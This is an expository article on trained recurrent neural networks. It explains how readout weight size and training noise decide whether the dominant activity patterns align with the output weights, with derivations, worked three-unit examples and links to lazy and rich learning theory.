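# Aligned and oblique dynamics in trained recurrent networks: how the largest activity patterns relate to the output

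## Recurrent networks, readouts and principal components

In a recurrent neural network, units feed back on one another, so the network's activity evolves over time. Researchers train such networks to turn input signals into output signals, for example to hold a value in memory, compare two stimuli or generate a rhythm. Neuroscientists also use trained networks as models of brain circuits, because training specifies what a network must produce but not how. In most of these models, the output is a weighted sum of the units' activity.

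The activity of hundreds of units tends to vary mainly along a few shared patterns, and principal component analysis is the standard way to find them. The network's output is a weighted sum of this activity, and the weights also define a pattern, which need not be one of the dominant ones. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues distinguished two cases in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (eLife, November 2024). In aligned dynamics, the dominant activity patterns are strongly correlated with the output weights. In oblique dynamics, they are nearly at right angles to the output weights, and the output comes from a small part of the total activity. Networks of both kinds can perform the same task, so the kind of network cannot be identified from the output alone.

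### The network equation

The networks in the 2024 study are rate-based, meaning that each unit has a smoothly varying activity level and does not emit individual spikes. The activities of all N units at time t form a list, x(t), which is the state of the network. It is convenient to treat the state as a point in a space with N dimensions, one per unit, and the activity over a trial as a path through that space. The state changes according to

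dx/dt = −x + Wφ(x) + W_in s(t) + ξ(t)

The leak term, −x, would on its own make every unit's activity decay towards zero as e^(−t), so time is measured in units of the decay's time constant. W is the N × N matrix of recurrent weights, whose entry W_ij sets how strongly unit j drives unit i. The function φ is tanh, applied to each unit separately. It limits the unit's output to between −1 and 1, which keeps the feedback between units from growing without bound. A few input signals, s(t), enter through the input weights W_in.

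The last term, ξ(t), is process noise. It has zero mean and is independent across units and time, with covariance E[ξ_i(t)ξ_j(t′)] = 2σ²δ_ij δ(t−t′), where σ sets its strength. Unlike measurement error, process noise changes the network's state, so the recurrent weights carry each fluctuation forward and may amplify or damp it.

A computer simulates the equation in short steps of length Δt:

x(t+Δt) = x(t) + Δt[−x(t) + Wφ(x(t)) + W_in s(t)] + σ√(2Δt) η

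η is a list of N standard normal random numbers, drawn anew at every step. Schuessler and colleagues used steps of 0.2 and, for their comparisons across tasks, networks of 512 units. They drew the initial recurrent weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N. They chose g = 1.5, which makes the untrained network's activity chaotic, so two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different paths.

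### The readout and training

The output at time t is

z(t) = w_out·x(t) = Σ_i w_out,i x_i(t)

where w_out is the list of readout weights. This readout is linear and takes the states directly, without passing them through tanh. Geometrically, it measures how far the state extends along the direction of w_out and multiplies the result by the length of w_out, the readout norm. Two states that differ only at right angles to w_out therefore give the same output at that moment. They need not give the same output later, because the recurrent weights can turn activity in any direction into activity along w_out.

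Training adjusts the weights to make the output follow a target signal. The loss is the mean squared difference between output and target at a chosen set of times in each trial. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, tracing the weight's effect through all the time steps of the trial. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After thousands of repetitions, the output is usually close to the target. Schuessler and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts each weight's step size to its past gradients.

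The loss depends on the state only through the sum w_out·x. With one output and 512 units, it does not directly constrain 511 of the 512 dimensions at any given moment. Activity in those dimensions must still allow the network to produce the right output later, but many different solutions to the same task remain possible, including aligned and oblique dynamics.

### Principal component analysis

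Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in state space along which activity varies most. Suppose a researcher records the state at P moments, subtracts each unit's average over time, and stacks the results into an N × P matrix X with one row per unit. The first principal component (PC) is the vector v₁ of length one for which the projection v₁·x(t) has the largest variance. Each later PC is the direction of largest variance among those at right angles to all earlier PCs, up to N in total.

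The PCs are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C = XXᵀ/P, and the eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along the k-th PC. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the activity, so the k-th PC's share is λ_k divided by their sum. The projections on different PCs are uncorrelated. The first few PCs, called the leading PCs, give the linear summary of the states with the smallest squared error possible for that number of directions. The activity outside them is called the trailing activity.

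PCA ranks directions only by variance, without reference to the output, and forces them to be at right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting AI models, counts both properties as limitations because variance alone can miss information that depends on context, and the underlying features may overlap in ways that orthogonal directions cannot represent.

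Researchers commonly infer what a network or brain area computes from its leading PCs. Saxena, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, explain the reasoning. Each unit's activity is approximately a weighted sum of a few underlying signals, so understanding those signals largely explains the units, and PCA finds signals that reproduce the units' activity with the least error. This is a good argument about the units, but it does not by itself extend to the output, which may depend on a direction that contributes little to most units. The same problem arises in regression, where Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, used four examples to show that components with small variance can matter as much as those with large variance. The question became pressing in neuroscience when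 Russo, Bittner and colleagues (2018), in *Motor Cortex Embeds Muscle-like Commands in an Untangled Population Response*, found that the leading activity in monkeys' motor cortex did not look like the muscle activity that motor cortex helps to produce. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, warn that low-dimensional descriptions can fail when analysts discard as noise modes that have a small share of the variance but are highly relevant to function.

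### Correlation between readout and activity

The definitions of aligned and oblique dynamics call for a measure of how closely the activity follows the readout weights. For one output at one moment, Schuessler and colleagues use

ρ(t) = w_out·x(t) / (‖w_out‖ ‖x(t)‖)

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. This is the cosine of the angle between the readout weights and the state. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If one first subtracts from each vector its own average over the units, the cosine becomes the ordinary correlation coefficient, hence the name correlation. Rearranging the definition gives

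z(t) = ρ(t) ‖w_out‖ ‖x(t)‖

so the output is the product of the correlation, the readout norm and the size of the activity. The task fixes the left-hand side, which is why the choice of readout norm has consequences for alignment.

The value at a single moment is a poor guide to a whole trial, since ρ(t) passes through zero whenever the output does. The general form covers many moments and several outputs at once:

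ρ = ‖W_outᵀX‖ / (‖W_out‖ ‖X‖)

W_out now has one column of readout weights per output. X is still the matrix of time-centred states, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The matrix W_outᵀX contains the outputs at all P moments. If a task has several conditions, the states from all of them go into X side by side. If trials are noisy, the researcher first averages over repetitions. The general ρ has no sign and lies between 0 and 1.

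For a single output, ρ² is the fraction of the activity's total variance that lies along the readout direction, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variance. With several outputs, ρ² is the average of these fractions, weighted by the squared length of each readout vector. For two perpendicular readout vectors of equal length, the fractions sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/2. Even if all the activity lies in the plane the two vectors span, ρ cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71, compared with 1 for a single output. Values of ρ from tasks with different numbers of outputs are therefore not directly comparable.

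In N dimensions, a randomly chosen readout direction has a correlation ρ of about 1/√N with the activity, which is 0.044 for 512 units. Near-orthogonality is therefore expected by chance in a large network, and some process is needed to bring the two directions together. For this reason, Schuessler and colleagues distinguish the regimes by how ρ scales with network size. It stays of order one in the aligned regime and falls as 1/√N in the oblique regime, as it would for random vectors. They regard the two regimes as limiting cases and allow for dynamics in between.

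### Counting the components that the output needs

Another way to measure alignment is to count PCs. D_x,90 is the number of PCs needed to capture 90% of the activity's variance. D_fit,90 is the number needed to reconstruct the output with an R² of 0.9. R² is one minus the reconstruction's squared error divided by the output's variance, so it is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than a constant.

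To obtain D_fit,90, Schuessler and colleagues ran each trained network on its task and applied PCA to the states. They then fitted the output to the projections on the first k PCs by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, and raised k until the fit was good enough. They left out the process noise because it would have degraded the output of networks with large readout weights. Averaging over noisy trials gave similar results.

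Both numbers refer to the same list of components, but D_x,90 depends only on the activity. The higher D_fit,90 is relative to D_x,90, the less of the output is found in the components that contain most of the activity.

### Two networks with the same output

Two three-unit networks illustrate the difference. The example resembles a schematic in the 2024 study, but its numbers are simple enough to work everything out by hand. Both networks output sin ωt.

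| | Aligned network | Oblique network |
|---|---|---|
| State x(t) | (10 sin ωt, 8 cos ωt, sin 3ωt) | (10 sin ωt/2, 8 cos ωt/2, sin ωt) |
| Readout weights w_out | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Output z(t) | sin ωt | sin ωt |
| Variance along PCs 1, 2 and 3 | 50, 32, 0.5 | 50, 32, 0.5 |
| Share of variance in PCs 1 and 2 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.78 | 0.078 |
| D_x,90 | 2 | 2 |
| D_fit,90 | 1 | 3 |

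Over whole cycles, a sine or cosine of amplitude A has variance A²/2, so the three units in each network have variances of 50, 32 and 0.5, for a total of 82.5. Their signals are uncorrelated over a full period (2π/ω for the aligned network and 4π/ω for the oblique one), so the covariance matrix is diagonal and each PC coincides with one unit. The first PC carries 50/82.5, or 61%, of the variance, and the first two carry 82/82.5, or 99.4%. In a real network every PC mixes many units, but rotating the activity and the readout weights together would leave all the numbers in the table unchanged.

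In both networks, the root-mean-square size of the output is √0.5 ≈ 0.707 and that of the state is √82.5 ≈ 9.08. The aligned network has a readout norm of 0.1, so its correlation is ρ = 0.707/(0.1 × 9.08) ≈ 0.78. The oblique network has a readout norm of 1, so ρ = 0.707/(1 × 9.08) ≈ 0.078. Because the sizes are the same in both networks, a readout norm ten times larger means a correlation ten times smaller.

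The two networks would have identical plots of variance per component, and plotting their first two PCs against each other would give the same ellipse. Only the timing differs. In the aligned network, the state goes round the ellipse once per output cycle, and the output is the first PC divided by ten. In the oblique network, the state goes round once every two output cycles. No weighted sum of sin(ωt/2) and cos(ωt/2) fits sin ωt better than a flat line does, so the first two PCs give an R² of exactly zero. The third PC contains the whole output but has only 0.6% of the variance, so an analyst who kept just enough components for 90% or even 99% of the variance would discard it.

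The zero applies only to linear reconstruction. Since sin ωt = 2 sin(ωt/2) cos(ωt/2), the product of the first two units' activities, divided by 40, equals the output at every moment. A flexible nonlinear decoder could therefore recover the output perfectly from the leading PCs of the oblique network, even though the readout gives them no weight. This would show that the leading PCs contain information about the output, but not that the output comes from them. The example also doesn't show whether the large, slow ellipse helps sustain the small oscillation, because it specifies the paths without the recurrent weights that would generate them.

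### What a large or small correlation implies

The correlation and the component counts usually go together, but only one direction of the inference is safe. Take a single output, and let ε be the fraction of the activity's variance that lies outside the first k PCs. A linear reconstruction from those k PCs then satisfies

R² ≥ 1 − ε/ρ²

Because projections on different PCs are uncorrelated, the variance of the output is the sum of a part from the leading PCs and a part from the trailing activity. If V is the total variance of the activity, the trailing part is at most ‖w_out‖²εV, and the variance of the whole output is ρ²‖w_out‖²V. Leaving out the trailing activity therefore lowers R² by at most ε/ρ². In the aligned example, ε = 0.006 and ρ² = 0.61, so two PCs must give an R² of at least 0.99. In the oblique example, ε and ρ² are equal, so the lower bound on R² is zero, and the actual R²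 is also zero.

A large correlation thus guarantees that the leading PCs nearly determine the output, but the reconstruction can also succeed when the correlation is small. For example, a network with state (10 sin ωt, 8 cos ωt, 0) and readout weights (0.1, 0, 5) again has output sin ωt, and the first PC again gives all of it. Yet ρ is only about 0.016, because the readout weights point almost entirely in a direction in which the activity does not vary. Judged by ρ alone, this network would seem more oblique than the one in the table. The arrangement is fragile, since any process noise in the third unit would reach the output magnified five times, but the example is still a reason to report D_fit,90 alongside ρ, as Schuessler and colleagues do.

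## Why the size of the readout weights constrains alignment

The task fixes the output, z = ρ‖w_out‖‖x‖, where ρ is the correlation between the readout weights w_out and the activity x. If a researcher chooses ‖w_out‖ before training and training leaves it roughly unchanged, the product ρ‖x‖ is roughly fixed too.

Schuessler and colleagues compared small and large initial readout weights. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_out²/N, which makes the readout norm close to σ_out. They set σ_out to 1/√N for small readouts and to 1 for large ones. With 512 units, a small readout has a norm of about 0.044 and a typical weight of about 0.002, while a large readout has a norm of about 1 and a typical weight of about 0.044. Standard machine-learning software uses the large scale by default.

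The argument depends on how each factor scales with the number of units, N. The target does not depend on N, so z is of order 1. The length of the state, ‖x‖, is √N times the root-mean-square activity of the units, so it is about √N when units have ordinary activity levels of order 1.

### Small readouts lead to aligned dynamics

With a small readout, the correlation, the readout norm and the size of the activity must scale as

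1 = 1 · 1/√N · √N

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so ‖x‖ must be at least √N times the output. This means the typical unit's activity must be at least as large as the output. It cannot be much larger, because tanh limits the signal each unit sends to the others, and activity decays through the leak unless recurrent input replaces it. The correlation therefore stays of order 1 regardless of network size, and the dynamics are aligned.

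This settles where a trained network must end up, but not how gradient descent gets there. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, worked out the path for a linear network, in which the identity replaces tanh. The network receives a constant input along a vector m, and its output must settle at a target value ẑ. Only the recurrent weights change. If m and w are vectors of length one, the state settles at x* = √N (I − W)⁻¹m and the output is z = w·x*/√N, so the readout norm is 1/√N. Gradient descent changes the weights at the rate

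dW/dτ = (ẑ − z)(I − Wᵀ)⁻¹ w mᵀ (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹

where τ is training time. If the recurrent weights start at zero, the first change is proportional to w mᵀ. This matrix has rank one, meaning that its output always lies along a single direction: it takes whatever activity lies along m and produces activity along w. The input drives the state along m, so training makes the state grow along the readout direction.

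This growth is easy to calculate when m and w are perpendicular, as two random vectors nearly are in a large network. The weight change ΔW = ẑ w mᵀ then solves the task exactly, and the state becomes √N(m + ẑw). For ẑ = 1, the state lies at 45 degrees to the readout weights, so ρ is 0.71 for any N. Gradient descent starts in the direction of w mᵀ, but its later steps add terms in w wᵀ, m mᵀ and m wᵀ. The total change still has rank at most two. The added terms matter for tasks with memory because w mᵀ only passes activity from m to w, whereas w wᵀ and m mᵀ feed activity back along its own direction and so change how long it lasts.

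With random initial weights W₀, the first weight change is proportional to Bᵀw mᵀBᵀ, where B = (I − W₀)⁻¹. Its directions are more complicated, but it is still rank one. In 2020, Schuessler and colleagues tested the rank directly in nonlinear networks trained on three tasks from neuroscience. After training, they replaced the weight change with its best approximation of rank R and raised R until the loss fell below 5% of its initial value. A rank between 2 and 10 was enough, although nothing in the training method limited the rank. Shuffling the entries of W₀ after training badly damaged performance in all but very weakly connected networks, which showed that the low-rank change also depended on the random initial weights. Pellegrino (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, later derived mathematical bounds that explain why gradient descent on low-dimensional tasks confines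 the weights to a few directions throughout training.

Low rank does not by itself produce alignment, however. Suppose the linear network above has a large readout, z = w·x*. A weight change of (ẑ/√N) w mᵀ then produces the target output, and the state becomes √N m + ẑw. This change has the same rank and uses the same two vectors as before, but for ẑ = 1 the readout direction now contributes a length of only 1 to a state of length √N. With 512 units, ρ is 0.044. Gradient descent also reaches the target in about N times fewer steps at the same learning rate, because each weight change has a larger effect on the output. With a large readout, training can therefore meet the target and stop before the activity changes much.

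In 2024, Schuessler and colleagues tested a nonlinear case by training networks of 512 units to produce a sine wave with a frequency of 0.1. An input pulse set the starting point, and each network then had to generate the wave on its own. The loss compared the output with 20 target points over two cycles, from t = 1 to t = 21, and training included no process noise. With small readout weights, the state settled on a limit cycle, a closed path to which nearby states return, and the output continued as a sine wave after the last target point. Adding noise after training did not disrupt it. Networks with different initial dynamics, or with noise during training, reached the same kind of solution.

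### Large readouts allow more than one solution

With a large readout, the identity reduces to 1 = ρ · 1 · ‖x‖. Oblique dynamics satisfy this with ordinary activity and a correlation of about 1/√N. A correlation of about 1 also works if ‖x‖ is about 1, which makes each unit's activity only about 1/√N. Intermediate combinations work too, so the readout norm alone does not determine the solution.

To see what training selects when there is no process noise, Schuessler and colleagues separated the state into the path x₀(t) that the untrained network would follow and a change Δx(t) due to training. They supposed that the change is small, with a length of about 1. The corresponding change in the output is

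Δz = ρ_Δ ‖w_out‖ ‖Δx‖

where ρ_Δ is the correlation between the readout weights and the change in the state. All three factors can be about 1, so tiny changes in each unit can add up to a full-sized output if they all push in the readout direction. Since the changes are small, a linear approximation describes them:

dΔx/dt ≈ ΔW φ(x₀) + [−I + (W₀ + ΔW)R′(x₀)]Δx

Here R′(x₀) is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of tanh at each unit's original activity. The first term is the new input that the weight change produces from the old activity. The bracketed term describes how a change in activity grows or decays once it is present. Which term accounts for the change depends on whether the untrained network has any lasting activity.

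That in turn depends on g, the scale of the initial recurrent weights. When activity is near zero, tanh is nearly the identity, so dx/dt ≈ (W − I)x. Activity along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ then changes as e^((λ−1)t), which grows if the real part of λ is above 1. The boundary where the real part equals 1 is called the stability line. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix W₀ fill a disk of radius g around zero. If g is below 1, they all have real parts below 1, and activity decays without input. If g is above 1, some cross the stability line, and activity becomes chaotic.

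### Decaying networks and the marginal solution

If g is below 1, x₀(t) soon vanishes, and so does the first term of the linear approximation. The network then has to create its own lasting activity, so training must push at least one eigenvalue of W₀ + ΔW across the stability line.

Schuessler and colleagues answered it with a network that holds one constant value. Its recurrent weights are W = (λ/N)uuᵀ, where the entries of u are independent standard normal numbers and λ is the leading eigenvalue. Any lasting state must lie along u, so x = σ_x u, where σ_x is the typical activity of a unit. Putting this into the network equation gives

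σ_x = λ · (1/N) Σ_i u_i tanh(σ_x u_i)

For large N, the average over units becomes an average over the normal distribution, and integration by parts turns it into σ_x⟨tanh′(σ_x u)⟩, where the angle brackets denote that average. A nonzero state therefore requires

λ = 1/⟨tanh′(σ_x u)⟩ ≈ 1 + σ_x²

because the slope of tanh near zero is tanh′(y) ≈ 1 − y². In words, the feedback must be slightly stronger than the leak, and the activity grows until the flattening of tanh has used up the excess. The smallest state that can generate a given output has the readout pointing straight along it, w_out = u/√N. The correlation is then 1 and the output is √N σ_x. An output of 1 needs σ_x = 1/√N, and so

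λ ≈ 1 + 1/N

With 512 units, the typical activity is 0.044 and the eigenvalue is 1.002. This is the marginal solution.

The solution is also fragile, since reducing the eigenvalue by 0.2% would eliminate the activity. A small displacement of the state along u shrinks only at the rate 2(λ − 1) = 2/N, so recovery takes 256 time constants for 512 units, and process noise accumulates over that whole time. A linear estimate gives σ_x a variance of (σ²/N)/(2/N) = σ²/2, so noise of strength σ = 0.2 would make it fluctuate by about 0.14, roughly three times its intended value. The state could not stay near its target and would wander to the mirror-image state, which has the opposite output.

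The sine-wave task gave the corresponding result for an oscillation. Starting from g = 0.7, the trained network with a large readout followed a limit cycle, and its output continued correctly after t = 21. Each unit's activity was only of order 1/√N, and a pair of eigenvalues lay just above the stability line. The cycle was visible only when the network started from a very small initial state, because the decay from an ordinary starting state would have been much larger than the cycle. When white noise with σ = 0.2 was added after training, the oscillation disappeared.

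### Chaotic networks and the lazy solution

If g is above 1, the untrained network never falls silent. Each unit's activity stays of order 1, so φ(x₀) has a length of about √N. To produce a change in the state of length 1, the first term of the linear approximation needs only

‖ΔW‖₂ ~ 1/√N

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. No eigenvalue of ΔW can exceed this norm. In a large network, the weight change is therefore too small to turn chaotic dynamics into a limit cycle. The network keeps following roughly the path it would have followed anyway, with small adjustments that make the readout pass through the target points. This is the lazy solution.

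The derivation strictly holds only for short trials, because small changes grow exponentially in a chaotic network and the linear approximation eventually breaks down. Schuessler and colleagues checked longer trials numerically and still found small weight changes and chaotic dynamics.

On the sine-wave task, the chaotic network with a large readout matched the target at the points where the loss was computed, but stopped producing the sine wave as soon as those points ended. Within the trained interval, its state stayed close to its original path. It formed no limit cycle, and no eigenvalue left the disk.

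The same study also tested how close this kind of learning is to linear. To first order, the output at each target time is a linear function of the recurrent weight changes. For 512 units and 20 target points, this gives 20 equations in 262,144 unknowns. These have infinitely many solutions, so the researchers computed the one with the smallest norm and compared it with the weight change that gradient descent found in the full nonlinear network. As the number of units N increased, the norms of both fell as 1/√N, while the difference between them fell faster, as 1/N. The linear solution is therefore a good approximation to the trained weights, but it is less accurate for the resulting output. When inserted into the full network, it fitted the targets better in larger networks but never perfectly, and its errors grew with time in the trial.

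The lazy solution is fragile because its path is chaotic. The trained correction has a length of about 1, whereas independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of 512 units has a length of about 4.5, even before the recurrent weights amplify it. The noise soon pushes the state off the path for which training computed the correction.

The following table compares how the noise-free solutions scale with N and how they behave on the sine-wave task.

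| | Aligned | Marginal | Lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout norm | 1/√N | 1 | 1 |
| Activity per unit | 1 | 1/√N | 1 |
| Change per unit due to training | 1 | 1/√N | 1/√N |
| Correlation ρ of the whole state | 1 | 1 | 1/√N |
| Outlying eigenvalues | One pair | One pair, just above the stability line | None |
| Output after the trained interval | Continues | Continues | Breaks down |

In the lazy column, the correlation of the whole state, ρ, is as small as in oblique dynamics even though ρ_Δ is about 1, because the activity from before training has a length of √N and is much larger than the change. A low ρ therefore cannot distinguish a lazy network from an oblique one, but comparing the network before and after training can, and so can letting it run beyond the trained interval. When Schuessler and colleagues added noise during training, oblique solutions replaced both the marginal and the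 lazy ones.

### Lazy and rich learning in feedforward networks

The term "lazy" comes from research on feedforward networks, in which activity passes through a fixed series of layers and never returns. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied what happens to such networks as the number of units per layer, the width, goes to infinity. For inputs a and b, the kernel is

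Θ(a, b) = Σ_p ∂f(a)/∂θ_p · ∂f(b)/∂θ_p

where f is the output and the sum runs over all the weights θ_p. It measures how much a training step on input b changes the output for input a. In general the kernel changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks it stays constant throughout training, so that for a squared-error loss the output follows a linear differential equation. They also remarked that each hidden unit's activity changes less and less as width grows, while the units' combined change remains significant. The lazy recurrent network works in the same way, with changes of 1/√N per unit that add up at the output.

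Almost any model, even one of finite width, can become lazy if its output scale is large enough. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed this in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* by multiplying a model's output by a factor α and rescaling the loss to match. If the initial output is zero, the weights move by only O(1/α) over a fixed training time, and the model stays within O(1/α) of its linear approximation. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, dividing the summed output by √m gives lazy training in the limit of large m, while dividing it by m lets the hidden units change substantially, which researchers now call rich learning or feature learning. The same factors distinguish large readout weights, of size 1/√N, from small ones, of size 1/N.

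The distinction has held up well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the same dependence on output scale in networks of finite width. Lazy training also makes feedforward networks generalize less well. Chizat and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks for images were less accurate when trained lazily. But the solution itself is stable, because a feedforward network computes its activity afresh from every input in a fixed number of steps, so a small correction to the weights has the same effect each time.

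A recurrent network must keep generating activity from its own earlier activity, so the same weights act repeatedly on any deviation. It therefore has to remain stable over time, a requirement that feedforward networks do not face. Schuessler and colleagues argue that this requirement explains why large readout weights lead to lazy learning in feedforward networks but to oblique dynamics in noisy recurrent ones.

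### How alignment emerges in linear networks

The 2020 analysis considered only the output at the end of a long trial. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, followed the whole course of training on a task that requires memory. Their network receives random input and must output a running sum in which past inputs fade as e^(−c*t). Without recurrent connections, activity fades as e^(−t). To remember for longer, the network needs an eigenvalue at 1 − c*. The input weights u, recurrent weights W and readout weights v are all trainable.

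When the initial weights are small, learning has two phases. During the first, the input and readout weights amplify each other:

du/ds ≈ a v,  dv/ds ≈ a u

where s is training time and a is a positive constant. The sum u + v grows as e^(as) while the difference u − v shrinks as e^(−as), so both vectors turn towards the average of their starting directions. Meanwhile the recurrent weights gain a rank-one part along that shared direction. Eventually its eigenvalue escapes from the disk of random eigenvalues. The wait is longer for smaller initial weights, but only logarithmically.

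From then on, two numbers describe the learning of all N(N + 2) weights: u, now the common size of the input and readout weights, and c, the rate at which the network forgets. They descend the loss

L(u, c) = u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c*) + 1/(2c*)

which reaches zero at u = 1 and c = c*. The terms with c in the denominator make the loss fall abruptly after a long plateau. In a simulation with 250 units, the escaping eigenvalue closely followed the predicted course.

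Alignment follows directly from the first phase, which concentrates the activity along the direction that the readout weights have also adopted. In the 2020 account, the readout stayed fixed and the activity grew towards it. Bordelon and colleagues let the readout turn as well, so the two directions meet in between.

They also found a condition for lazy learning that involves the task. Suppose that the eigenvalues of the initial recurrent weights fill a disk of radius σ, with σ below 1. In the limit of infinite width, the network can learn the task lazily only if

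1 − σ < c* < 1 + σ

A large readout makes lazy learning possible only if the untrained network already contains suitable time scales, meaning that the required eigenvalue, 1 − c*, already lies inside the disk. A network with σ = 0.98 learned to forget at a rate of 0.3 without any visible movement of its eigenvalues. If σ and the target rate are both 0.2, the required eigenvalue of 0.8 lies far outside the disk, and the recurrent weights have to change substantially whatever the output scale.

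These lazy networks are not chaotic. The integration task supplies input throughout, which gives even a stable network lasting activity to reuse. The lazy solution for the sine wave required chaos because the input in that task was one brief pulse, and only a chaotic network remained active after it.

Bordelon and colleagues summarize the 2024 study as showing that lazy learning leads to oblique dynamics. This is true of the small correlation, but it omits that noise makes lazy solutions untenable and training replaces them. The networks Bordelon and colleagues study have no process noise. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, added it to nearly the same model and found that, without a penalty on large weights, noise drives the readout norm towards zero, so training does not always preserve the initial norm.

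### Recurrent and deep networks in one theory

*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) also compares recurrent networks with feedforward ones. A recurrent network that runs for T steps does the same computation as a deep network with T layers that all have the same weights. The theory describes both kinds of network after training, in the limit of large N, by how similar the activity is between any two inputs and any two time steps. It assumes readout weights at the small scale, 1/N, so it applies to the setting in which aligned dynamics arise.

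The theory predicts that a small readout does not always give a recurrent network an outlying eigenvalue. Bauer and colleagues compared recurrent and deep networks on tasks with an input only at the first step and a target only at the last. Both networks learn features of the task, but their representations are identical when the learning signal is below a critical strength. Above that strength, the recurrent network's states at different times begin to point in similar directions, and an eigenvalue leaves the disk that contains the others. The deep network has no such transition because its layers can change independently. Simulations with 2,048 linear units and four input patterns agreed with the prediction.

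Sharing weights also helped when a task had targets at only some time steps. The recurrent network filled in the missing steps sensibly, whereas the deep network's output at those steps fell back towards the mean. The noise in this theory acts on the weights during training, not on the network's state, so the theory does not address how process noise would affect a large readout.

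## How noise during training produces oblique solutions

When a network with a large readout trains with process noise, an oblique solution replaces the marginal and lazy ones. Schuessler and colleagues trained a network of 512 units on the sine-wave task, with a large readout and process noise of strength σ = 1/√2. After training, the output was a noisy sine wave, each unit's activity was of order 1, and the state followed a limit cycle nearly at right angles to the readout weights. Two eigenvalues lay outside the disk, with larger real parts than in the aligned network. Noise in the plane of the two leading PCs was of order 1/√N, so it barely disturbed the timing of the cycle. The scale g of the initial recurrent weights made no qualitative difference.

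Two simplified models explain this result. A linear network whose training can be solved exactly shows how gradient descent reduces noise in the output. A nonlinear network that must sustain its own activity shows why the activity also has to grow and become less aligned with the readout.

### Bias and variance

Noise splits the output into an average, z̄, and a fluctuation, δz, which averages to zero. For a target ẑ, the expected squared error is

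L = (z̄ − ẑ)² + var(δz)

The first part, L_bias, measures how far the average output is from the target. The second, L_var, measures how much the output fluctuates around its average.

The readout norm determines how strongly the noise affects the output. Without recurrent connections, the noise and the leak balance to give the activity a variance of σ² in every direction of state space, so the output has a variance of σ²‖w_out‖². For σ = 1 and 256 units, the output variance is 1 with a large readout and 0.004 with a small one. Training with a small readout therefore proceeds almost as it would without noise.

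Schuessler and colleagues analysed a linear network with a large readout and a constant input:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + w_in + ξ(t)

The input vector w_in has length √N, which gives each unit ordinary activity. The average output must settle at ẑ. Gradient descent changes only the recurrent weights W, which start at zero.

The bias falls quickly, because gradient descent again finds the lazy solution, a weak connection of size about 1/√N from the input direction to the readout direction. The error in the average output shrinks in proportion to

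e^(−2Nητ)

where η is the learning rate and τ is the number of training steps. The fluctuations remain as large as they were.

### How negative feedback grows along the readout

Reducing the fluctuations takes a different change in the weights. Suppose that W = λ₋ w_out w_outᵀ, so that activity along the readout direction feeds back onto itself with strength λ₋. Projecting the network equation onto w_out gives an equation for the output's fluctuation alone:

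dδz/dt = −(1 − λ₋)δz + w_out·ξ(t)

If λ₋ is negative, the feedback opposes every deviation, which then decays at the rate 1 − λ₋ instead of 1. The variance of such a process is the noise strength divided by the decay rate:

L_var = σ²/(1 − λ₋)

Gradient descent follows the slope of this expression:

dλ₋/dτ = −ησ²/(1 − λ₋)²

Starting from λ₋ = 0, integration gives (1 − λ₋)³ = 3ησ²τ + 1, and therefore

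λ₋ = 1 − (3ησ²τ + 1)^(1/3)

L_var = σ²(3ησ²τ + 1)^(−1/3)

Assuming this form for W involves no loss of generality, because the gradient of L_var is proportional to w_out w_outᵀ throughout training. Training therefore creates a negative feedback loop along the readout. After many steps, the loop's strength grows as τ^(1/3) and the output variance falls as τ^(−1/3).

Progress becomes very slow as the variance shrinks. Halving the variance takes 7/(3ησ²) steps, reducing it to a quarter takes nine times as many, and reducing it to a tenth takes 143 times as many. For σ = 1 and 256 units, even halving the variance takes about 1,200 times as long as reducing the error in the average output by a factor of e.

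The two processes also interact, since the feedback weakens the average output along with the fluctuations. The connection from the input has to grow in compensation. Its coefficient, in units of 1/√N, becomes

b = ẑ(1 − λ₋) − √N ρ_io

where ρ_io is the small chance correlation between the input and readout vectors. This adjustment is so fast that L_bias stays near zero while L_var slowly declines. Simulations with 256 units agreed with the theory in both phases. Schuessler and colleagues had to raise the learning rate by a factor of 256 for the second phase, because a single rate would have made the first phase unstable or the second too slow to observe. Small deviations from the theory appeared late in training and shrank as 1/N in larger networks.

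The feedback could reduce the output variance to σ²/N, as low as with a small readout, but only if λ₋ reached about −N, which would take about N³/(3ησ²) training steps. Strong feedback also becomes harmful if it is delayed. In a simulation with time steps of length Δt, each time step multiplies a deviation by 1 − Δt(1 − λ₋). With Δt = 0.2, this factor is zero at λ₋ = −4, where the variance reaches its minimum of 0.4σ². Stronger feedback overshoots, and below λ₋ = −9 the deviation grows at every time step.

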